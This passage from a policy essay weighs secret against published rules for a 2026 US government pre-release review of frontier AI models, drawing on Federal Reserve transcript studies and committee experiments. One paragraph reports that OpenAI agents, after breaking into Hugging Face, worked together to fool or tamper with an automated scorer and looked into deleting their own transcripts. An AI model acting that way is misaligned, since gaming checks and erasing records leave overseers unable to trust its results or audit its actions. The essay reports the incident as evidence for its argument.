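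Elster recommends combining closed committees with public debate by the full assembly. Italy wrote its constitution this way after the Second World War. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, sponsored a motion to keep general political programs out of the text, then partly gave way to the Communist leader, Palmiro Togliatti. Damele thinks Fanfani could hardly have done so in the public assembly. But the members settled their differences with wording vague enough for each side to read in its own way. A safety board could similarly agree that safeguards are "sufficient" while its members meant different things by the word. Its published reasons would then hide the disagreement unless the board defined the word.

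Closed deliberation also depends on including someone who will disagree. Chambers thinks decision-makers can ask themselves in private whether a policy serves the public, but often can't tell without outside challenge whether they have the best reasons for it. The book *Secret Government* (2021) defends closed deliberation in legislatures only if there is outside accountability and the members are chosen in a particular way, whereas OpenAI's executives choose their own advisers.

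## The case for secrecy, and the undisclosed US review of 2026

People who defend closed meetings usually still want the decision-makers to publish their rules and reasons. The US government began reviewing frontier models before release in 2026, but it has not published the terms of the review, the names of the organizations that get early access to models, or the law it relies on. Officials have said little in public to justify this secrecy, so any account of their case has to draw on the president's order, a few remarks to reporters, the government's response to a lawsuit, and arguments they could make but mostly haven't.

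### Reasons for withholding the rules

Attackers can learn from the details of a security test. To find out whether a model can break into a well-protected system, testers need realistic targets and examples of working attacks, and criminals could use both. A full description of the tests would also show foreign governments which weaknesses worry US officials most.

AI tests have the further problem that if the questions appear online, a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and the score will no longer measure what the model can do. A model may also try to cheat. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the nonprofit METR found that the agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*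 (2026) cites these findings to show why the public urgently needs to see the government's rules. The findings are also a good reason not to publish how the government scores its tests.

Companies can design their products to get around a published threshold. When the US limited exports of AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed a version that fell just within the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later. Limits on the computing power used to train a model have similar weaknesses, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A developer can arrange its training to stay under the limit, better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and extra training that uses little computing power can add new abilities afterwards.

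Companies may also share more information if they trust the government to keep it private. An official came close to making this argument about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where AI companies and the government find and fix software flaws together. GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosures when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, and the official said that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged." That is some evidence that companies want confidentiality for the flaws they report, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a review with published rules.

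Finally, rivals can learn from disclosures, including Chinese developers trying to catch up. A company that submits a model for review reveals what the model can do, roughly when it will launch and which customers will get it first.

When reporters asked about the review framework in August, officials made none of these arguments. An unnamed White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no response. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

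### From the June order to the August framework

The government became more involved after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

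The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system. It classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, though it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the threshold is also classified, but Constantin reports that it is.

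Days later, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed.

On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used this authority to control access to a model. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech builds litigation software on such models, said in a court declaration that Legion had received no notice and that nobody had disclosed the criteria for the decision. Access to Mythos 5 came back first for an undisclosed group of trusted partners. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, and the shutdown ended on July 1, after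 19 days.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these two cases made the review voluntary in name only. The think tank sees the shutdown of Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and it limited its launch because the government asked. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and the company may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

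The White House said on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. The next day, officials went over it with selected companies. They did not plan to release it to anyone outside the process, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Yet officials also told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor.

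Outsiders know about the contents from people at those meetings. They described a covered model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities that could threaten national security, but said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art." The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

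The framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9. The Hugging Face break-in was one such incident. Axios also found that the companies involved were essentially relying on memory for what the framework required. They had seen a draft and sent back changes before the White House presented the result.

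### The fight over disclosure

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity as well as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was considering its own AI rules.

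On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that helps run the review. It asked for the text of the framework and GOLD EAGLE's terms, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for both programs. It had received no records when it sued on September 1.

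The nonprofit argued that it needed the records quickly because companies release new models every few weeks or months. If the rules were published a year later, it would be too late to influence the reviews they described. The nonprofit also submitted a declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator whose colleagues were about to vote on SB 813, a bill on AI standards that might overlap with the federal framework. Becker wrote that the Legislature could not harmonize the bill with the framework without seeing it.

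In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still refused to release the records, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On October 30, the cyber director's office sent the nonprofit a letter saying it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list of withheld documents with the legal grounds for withholding each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the entries.

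| Withheld records | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," 7 pages | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority, 7 pages | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, but only if the government has properly classified it. The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." But in August, the unnamed White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework since. US rules have long let agencies classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official is personally involved.

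Exemption 3 covers records that another law requires the government to withhold. Here that law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also supports GOLD EAGLE. It protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. A company's submission might qualify, but it is harder to see how the Act could cover a whole set of rules that officials wrote.

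The government applied Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, only to the messages about trusted partners. It said the names came from confidential customer lists that the AI companies had submitted for national security purposes.

Exemption 5 protects certain internal government documents. The government relied on the attorney-client, presidential communications and deliberative process privileges. The presidential privilege may be its better argument for withholding the framework, because it can cover finished documents and the deliberative process privilege doesn't normally protect a finished policy. But officials had already gone over the framework with private companies, which makes it harder to describe as an internal document.

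The government also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is a strong claim, because the document includes a 30-day time limit that the president's order had already made public. Bot Mutiny's November 6 account found no court ruling on any of these exemptions.

### Which secrets protect anyone

Export controls show that a government can publish a rule without publishing everything behind it. For decades, US rules have specified the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels at which products need a license. De Mooy points out that companies could therefore work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the same for AI, with public criteria to determine which models need review and secret tests to assess those models.

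The comparison is imperfect because an engineer knows the key length of an encryption product before it exists, while a developer may not know how well a model can hack until it has paid to train the model and tested it. A public rule based on cyber capabilities would therefore have to be vaguer than one based on key length, but it could still be useful. OpenAI's published definition of a critical cyber capability describes what kind of model would meet the threshold without helping readers attack anything.

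Nvidia's redesigned chip shows that companies do exploit precise limits. But the US kept publishing its chip rules and changed the numbers. It can do the same for AI and keep the right to review a model that falls just below the threshold. Gaming the threshold is also a strange worry in a voluntary system, since a company that wants to avoid the review can decline. If companies can't really decline, they have a stronger claim to know the rules.

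Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark tests. Protect Democracy did not ask for them, and De Mooy agrees that some technical details should stay classified. But Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote in August that the government should establish public, standardized testing tools, and that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure. He may be right about tests of general reliability, but secrecy seems clearly better for tests that involve unpatched flaws in real software, at least until someone fixes the flaws.

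The security argument supports withholding much less of the framework. A description of the secure environment might help a thief trying to steal a model during the review, so officials could reasonably remove it. They would have more trouble explaining how an attacker could use the definition of a covered model, the length of the review, the possible outcomes or a developer's right to appeal. Nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them, or what happens if they run out. De Mooy would let the government classify specific technical findings, but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself."

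Keeping the rules secret may also make companies less willing to cooperate, although confidentiality is meant to encourage cooperation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Companies want the government to protect the models they submit, but they also want to read the terms first, so the government could publish the terms and keep the submissions private.

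The case for hiding the names of the trusted partners is stronger. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal that access, and AI companies have an ordinary commercial interest in keeping their customers' identities private. Some partners may be willing to be named, but others could have good reasons to refuse. These concerns don't justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners, the number chosen, the industries they come from or how to apply. About 100 organizations have reportedly received access, and disclosing how many of them are hospitals would not help a criminal.

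Security doesn't justify hiding the legal basis, and the government hasn't claimed that it does. It withheld the draft executive order under Exemption 5 alone. The draft is also an odd record to offer on this subject, because it dates from nine days before the president signed the order and more than two months before officials finished the framework. The government can keep its lawyers' advice private and still name the statutes it relies on. Naming them matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. An executive order can't create a mandatory licensing system unless Congress has already granted the power, so a developer needs to know whether an official is asking for a delay or ordering one.

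### Favoritism and the advantage of large companies

Critics say officials could use this secrecy to reward friendly companies and punish others. They also say the arrangement helps large AI companies at the expense of small ones, whatever officials intend.

Suspicion of favoritism rests partly on the administration's record. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy that the administration has used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favorable treatment and retaliated against AI companies. A federal judge supported part of this account on August 28, ruling that the government's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Those attempts included the Pentagon's decision to label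 the company a supply chain risk, which the judge found "illegal and baseless."

That ruling concerned a separate dispute and does not show that the June 12 export controls were also retaliation. The Center for American Progress, which harshly criticized the review, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, which fits a general worry about hacking at least as well as a grudge against one company.

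Other charges are hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. It also imagines the president blocking one company's model and approving a competitor's because his family had invested in the competitor. Nobody has produced evidence that either has happened. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces." The remark describes an incentive to please officials, but doesn't show that any official has taken advantage of it.

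The evidence that large companies have an advantage is firmer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the conversations. The large companies could therefore ask for changes to rules that their smaller competitors had not read.

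It is less clear how much this has hurt the smaller companies. Tom Chavez, who runs a startup studio, said in a declaration for Protect Democracy that secret rules favor established companies because young ones have no government-relations departments. Another investor, Griff Bohm, said that he can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknowable one. Both have money at stake, and they were mostly predicting harm, not measuring it. The rules have also hurt the largest developers. Anthropic could not offer its two most advanced models to customers for almost three weeks, while developers of open models do not have to go through the review.

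Businesses that build on these models have a more concrete complaint. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6, approved partners had almost two weeks to use a model their competitors could not. Rothrock does not know whether Legion's competitors were among those partners, and he has no way to apply for the next preview. His competitors may have had no head start, or they may have earned one under criteria anyone would consider fair. The government could resolve much of this complaint by publishing the criteria without the partners' names.

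## Does publishing transcripts make a committee less frank?

It is hard to test whether an audience makes people less frank, because researchers need a record of what the same people said when they thought no outsider would ever find out. The US Federal Reserve accidentally created one. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee believed that nobody kept transcripts of their meetings. They then discovered that staff had kept 17 years of them, and within weeks they were holding meetings whose transcripts they expected to be made public. Economists have been comparing the two periods ever since.

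### The transcripts in the files

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates, usually at eight meetings a year. It has 19 seats, seven for governors based in Washington and 12 for the presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All members join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. One of the governors chairs the committee, as Alan Greenspan did from 1987 to 2006.

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and later recorded over the tapes. Members did not know that staff first transcribed each tape and filed the transcript. Most members learned about the files in a conference call on October 15, 1993, days before a congressional hearing, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The news surprised even many of the Fed's top officials, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*.

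Greenspan opposed publication. He told Congress that members tested new ideas on one another and rejected many. If they had to worry about publicity, he said, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." But pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year lag. It formally extended the rule to future meetings in February 1995, though members had expected this since late 1993.

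Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event, rather than an experimenter, changed the conditions under which people worked. The committee did not open its records to improve its discussions, and most members did not expect the change, which makes it easier to attribute a change in their behavior to publicity.

### Turning speech into measures

Committee members who expect outsiders to observe them may prepare and argue better (the discipline effect), but they may also hold back dissent (the conformity effect). Both effects should be strongest in people with what economists call career concerns, who care what outsiders think of their ability, out of pride or because they want a better job. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young Reserve Bank president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more gently.

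Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in about 5.5 million words of transcripts from Greenspan's 149 meetings. They concentrated on two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, drawing on weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, so they had to improvise more. The researchers expected discipline mainly in the economic discussion and conformity mainly in the policy discussion.

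To measure what people talked about, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics in a large body of text without anyone defining them beforehand. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and each speech is a mixture of topics. The chance that any given word in speech *d* is the word *v* is:

*p*(*d*, *v*) = Σₖ θ(*d*, *k*) × β(*k*, *v*)

Here θ is the share of the speech that belongs to topic *k*, and β is the probability of the word within that topic. Suppose a member gives 60% of a speech to inflation and 40% to trade, and "price" makes up 5% of the inflation topic and 1% of the trade topic. About 3.4% of the words in the speech should be "price." The researchers worked backward from the words to the topics and shares that best explained them. They set the number of topics at 40.

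They then needed to know which topics revealed a member's views on policy. The economist Ellen Meade had already read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. Hansen and his colleagues picked out the topics that best predicted these disagreements. From those topics, they calculated how widely each member ranged, how closely the member followed the rest of the committee, and how likely the member was to be agreeing with Greenspan. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

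### New members and experienced ones

The meetings became more scripted after the change. In the policy discussion, the average member used 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Publicity may not have been the only reason, because the economy was also changing and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short interruptions.

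Hansen and colleagues therefore compared new members with experienced ones. Outsiders already have an opinion of someone who has spent 20 years at the Fed, while a newcomer still has a reputation to make, so publicity should affect the newcomer more. For each measure *y* of how member *i* spoke at meeting *t*, they estimated:

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η*E*ᵢₜ + φ(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

The term α captures each member's usual habits, and δ captures anything that affected the whole committee at that meeting, such as a recession. *E* is the member's years of experience in the Fed system, *T* is 1 after the change and 0 before it, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient of interest, φ, measures how much the effect of experience changed once members expected publication. The researchers used data from the four years on either side of the change for the 19 members who were serving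 when it happened.

The table shows how a new member's behavior changed compared with that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The percentages are relative to the average for all members before the change.

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers spoken | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data topics | +24% | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
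| Questions | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −1% to −7%, depending on the measure | +5.5% on one of three measures |
| Estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, the newcomers brought more data and raised subjects their colleagues had not, which the researchers saw as discipline. In the policy discussion, the newcomers withdrew from the back-and-forth, made a few long statements and kept to fewer topics, which the researchers saw as conformity.

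Some of these results are stronger than others. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990 and, reassuringly, found almost no statistically significant effects. But the estimated rise in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5%, about as large as the estimate for the real date, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The shift toward data topics is better evidence of discipline, because the false date produced a fall in those topics. The evidence that newcomers agreed more with Greenspan is also fairly weak, because the effect was small and lost statistical significance when the researchers used 70 topics, which fitted the text better than 40. The drop in questions is much larger, and it matters for a safety board, where a question may be the easiest way to raise a doubt.

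### Why the researchers think discipline won

If newcomers prepared more but challenged their colleagues less, the committee could have ended up with more information or less. Hansen and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring members' influence. Their method resembles PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links they receive from other important pages. A member scored highly if other influential members later discussed the same topics. They measured this from the first part of a meeting to the second, and from one meeting to the next.

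After the change, newcomers' influence on the committee's next meeting rose by between 0.8% and 5.5% relative to experienced members, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan at that meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%. The researchers reasoned that colleagues would take up a newcomer's topics only if the newcomer had something useful to say, so the gain from preparation must have outweighed the loss from conformity.

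The test is clever, but it measures information only indirectly, through influence. Someone who sticks to subjects that the committee is bound to discuss again will look influential without having told anyone anything new. This is a particular problem for the results on influence from one meeting to the next, because newcomers were also narrowing their topics in the policy discussion. The researchers conclude that publicity changed what the policymakers knew, but they do not claim that US monetary policy improved as a result.

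### Dissent and argument

Greenspan's committee disagreed far more than its votes suggested. Based on her reading of the transcripts, Meade (2005) reports in *The FOMC* that members disagreed in discussion about 30% of the time but officially dissented 7.5% of the time. She cites research showing a similar gap on the US Supreme Court of the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of official decisions.

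*Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004; journal version 2008) used the same data and found that members voiced less disagreement once they expected the transcripts to be published, both about the current interest rate and about the committee's stated leaning for future policy. This is the most direct evidence that Greenspan's fear was justified. But the study compares the whole committee before and after 1993, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Hansen and his colleagues used the same record of dissent to compare newcomers with experienced members. Newcomers seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

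To test whether members still gave reasons for their views, the political scientists Woolley and Gardner counted words and phrases that signal a reasoned argument, such as those that introduce a premise or a conclusion. After controlling for other influences, they found that the move to publication had no effect on how much members reasoned. The chair made a large difference, and members reasoned more when they disagreed more often and shared the speaking time more equally. This count doesn't measure how good the arguments were, but it is evidence against the view that members of a committee offer only platitudes once their transcripts are published.

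A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), suggests that a committee can become less frank and still give better advice. It fits a mathematical model of the committee to records from 1970 to 2008. In the model, each member has imperfect information about whether the economy is in a boom or a recession, personally leans toward higher or lower rates, and wants outsiders to think they are competent and unbiased. The study then estimates how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without publicity.

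Publicity reduced dissent but made correct recommendations more likely overall, with members doing better in recessions and worse in booms. The gain came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings to look competent. A safety board might benefit in the same way if an executive who always favors launching felt obliged to judge each AI model on the evidence. But the result depends on the study's modeling assumptions, including its simple division of the economy into two states.

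The two studies agree that publicity did more good than harm and broadly agree about what changed at the Fed, but they agree much less about who changed and why. Hansen and his colleagues credit better preparation, which Iaryczower and colleagues leave out of their newer model. Hansen's team also found stronger effects when they dropped the governors other than Greenspan from their sample. Iaryczower and colleagues, however, estimate that governors care more about their reputations than Reserve Bank presidents do. In their study, publicity made governors conform more and presidents conform less.

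### Why a warning can cost the speaker

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why an expert might keep quiet even if everyone is honest and reasonable.

Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.8. Half of the experts who might assess it are good and are right 90% of the time. The other half guess, so they are right 50% of the time. Nobody knows which experts are good, including the experts. An expert chosen at random is therefore right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

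One expert concludes that the model is dangerous and says so. An honest expert would give this warning 70% of the time if the model were dangerous and 30% of the time if it were safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(warning) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

P(dangerous, given a warning) = (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The warning has nearly doubled the estimated chance of danger, from 20% to 37%, so the board should certainly want to hear it. But outsiders can use the same warning to judge the expert. A good expert would issue a warning in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of cases, and a guesser would do so in 50%. If nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous:

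P(good expert, given a warning) = (0.5 × 0.26) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.34

P(good expert, given agreement that the model is safe) = (0.5 × 0.74) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.60

The public initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is good. That falls to 34% if the expert warns the board and rises to 60% if the expert agrees with everyone else. Warnings hurt the expert's reputation because most models in the example are safe, so most warnings are false alarms, and experts who guess raise more of them. An expert who cares enough about reputation will therefore stay silent.

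This incentive depends on whether the public knows who said what. If the public learns only what the board decided, it can't think less of the person who objected. If it learns that one of five members objected, but not which one, all five share the damage to their reputations. Colleagues and bosses still know who spoke, so a closed meeting doesn't protect an expert from an executive who dislikes bad news.

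Andrea Prat, one of the economists who later studied the Fed transcripts, made a more general version of this argument in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). According to the summary in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), the public always benefits from seeing the consequences of an expert's action but can lose from seeing the action itself. An expert whose actions are visible may ignore private information and do what people expect a capable expert to do.

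In the example too, staying silent helps the expert's reputation only about half as much if the public eventually learns whether the model was dangerous. An expert who turns out to be right then has a 64% chance of being good, and one who turns out to be wrong has a 17% chance. When deciding what to say, the worried expert still thinks the model is probably safe, so the expert's expected reputation is 34% after a warning and 47% after agreeing.

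A successful warning about an AI model may never get this test. If the board listens and withholds the model, the public may never find out whether the expert prevented a disaster or needlessly delayed a safe product.

The calculation assumes that the public takes each statement at face value. If people expected experts to hide their worries, they would give them less credit for agreeing. They might also admire an expert who spoke up, and being known for courage could make up for a poorer reputation for accuracy. The example shows how the penalty for a false alarm could exceed the reward for being right, but not that it does in any real company.

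### A laboratory test

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) tested a related idea with 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, two students formed a committee and a third observed them. The committee had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, and each color was equally likely. Each member had a 25% chance of knowing the jar's color. Otherwise, the member saw one ball from the jar, and the ball matched the jar's color only 55% of the time.

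The two members told each other which color they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose blue unless both voted for red. The observer then learned the right answer and estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. The members' pay depended only on that estimate, not on whether the committee's decision was correct.

Some observers saw only the committee's decision, others also saw how each member voted, and a third group could follow the whole discussion. The table shows how often the committees were wrong.

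| What the observer saw | Wrong when blue was right | Wrong when red was right | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and individual votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When an observer could follow the discussion, members had a reason to stick to their first answer, because changing it suggested that they had not known the color. Poorly informed members who heard a partner claim to know that the other color was right always switched their vote if the observer saw only the decision, but switched less than half the time if the observer saw everything. They had some reason to doubt their partner, since about half of the members who claimed in front of an observer to be well informed were lying. James Madison also worried that debating the US Constitution in public would make delegates stick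 to their first positions.

Stubbornness made it harder for two people to agree on red, so committees stayed with blue, the default, more often. That helped when blue was right and hurt when it was wrong. A safety board that needs unanimous agreement to launch a model might therefore approve fewer dangerous models if it met in public, but also hold back safe ones more often. If the launch goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, the same stubbornness would let dangerous models through more often. It is therefore worth checking which decision is the default before opening a board's meetings.

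Publishing the votes alone did almost as much damage as publishing everything, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that it would do none. About 19% of well-informed members lied to their partners in private about the color they had seen, apparently to look better by comparison. This suggests that publishing board members' final positions could affect their private discussion.

The experiment leaves out much of what could make publicity useful. The students could not prepare, so the discipline effect could not appear, and they had no financial reason to get the answer right. Members of a safety board presumably do care whether their model helps someone attack a hospital. The results show that a desire to look competent can make a discussion worse, but the effect would probably differ in size in a company.

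### One committee and one chairman

Almost all the evidence from real meetings comes from one committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, mostly under Alan Greenspan, a chairman with unusual authority. Members nearly always adopted his proposals unchanged. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) notes that the committee's decisions have historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. Dissent may have been rare because it seemed pointless, whether or not transcripts would be published.

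The Fed's experience is relevant to AI companies partly because Hansen and his colleagues describe Greenspan's committee as something like a group of advisers to a single decision-maker, which is also how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works. But a full term for a Fed governor is 14 years, and Greenspan could not simply replace a colleague who annoyed him, whereas OpenAI's executives appoint their advisers for one year. Those advisers may already hold back for fear of the executives. Publicity could make that worse or give them some protection, and we can't learn which from the Fed's experience.

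Transcripts also omit anything that members say outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Swank and colleagues argue that publishing transcripts encourages such conversations, because members can settle their differences in private and then present a united front. In their model, this is typically worse than an ordinary closed meeting if some members are left out, because the decision draws on less information. They found the Fed data broadly consistent with this, though private conversations are hard to observe. Such conversations probably don't explain the newcomers' behavior, since Hansen's results grew stronger when the governors, who had the easiest access to Greenspan, were excluded.

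*How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) reports that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Their rate of dissent fell from more than five a year to one every five years. Reserve Bank presidents kept dissenting, and did so 72 times from 1994 to 2013.

The Fed was already publishing individual votes before 1993, so changes other than the publication of transcripts may have made members more alike. Lacker (2024) suggests that the governors became more involved in choosing Reserve Bank presidents and that expectations about what members should say in public shifted.

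In September 2024, Michelle Bowman voted against a half-point rate cut, the first dissent by a governor since 2005. Governors dissented five times in 2025, which was about their yearly average before 1993. Bowman and Christopher Waller dissented in July, and Stephen Miran did so at each of the three remaining meetings. All five votes were for lower interest rates, which President Trump was publicly demanding, so the increase isn't necessarily a sign of greater candor. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) predicts a lasting rise in dissent, with its size depending on who succeeds Jerome Powell as chair and how political the Fed's decisions become.

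*Fed Transparency and Policy Expectation Errors* (Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in late 2023 the Fed was still publishing its transcripts with a five-year lag. Governors can evidently dissent often under the same rule that once coincided with near-unanimity, which suggests that politics and the committee's composition matter at least as much as the transcripts.

### What to publish, and when

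The Fed's members changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. A shorter delay might have had a larger effect, because more members would still be in their jobs or looking for new ones, but the Fed never tried one. The delay also kept useful information from investors. Fischer and colleagues estimate that immediate access to the transcripts and staff forecasts would have helped investors predict how far the Fed would cut rates in the recessions of 2001 and 2008. At most, investors could have foreseen another 1.25 percentage points of cuts six months ahead. The estimate assumes that members would have said the same things if the transcripts were published immediately, which is doubtful given the rest of the evidence.

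The Bank of England chose a different arrangement after Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practices in 2014. At the time, its Monetary Policy Committee met for two days every month. Members usually debated freely on the first day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In August 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not transcripts of the first.

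Hansen and his colleagues think this division fits their findings. Members have already done their thinking by the second day, so publicity can make them prepare better arguments without disrupting a live discussion. A safety board could likewise discuss test results in private, then have each member explain a final position on the record. The researcher with six strange test runs could mention them in the private session without having to defend a theory about them in public.

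The Zurich experiment is a reason for caution. Its participants also talked in private before taking a position that outsiders could see, and some misled each other to look good later. The Bank's eight-year delay in publishing transcripts should weaken that temptation, but AI companies replace their models far sooner than that.

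## Do open-meeting laws move the decision out of the meeting?

Alan Greenspan could prepare his colleagues for a Fed meeting by visiting them one at a time in their offices, where no transcript recorded what he said. Open-meeting laws have the same weakness, because members can hold their discussions elsewhere. The United States has had such a law for some federal agencies since 1977, long enough to see where those discussions moved.

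### What the Sunshine Act opens

Congress passed the Government in the Sunshine Act in 1976, after Vietnam and Watergate had made the public more watchful of government. The Act covers only agencies led jointly by two or more members, most of whom the president appoints to those posts with the Senate's consent. Between 50 and 70 agencies qualify, according to two counts by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. They include the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

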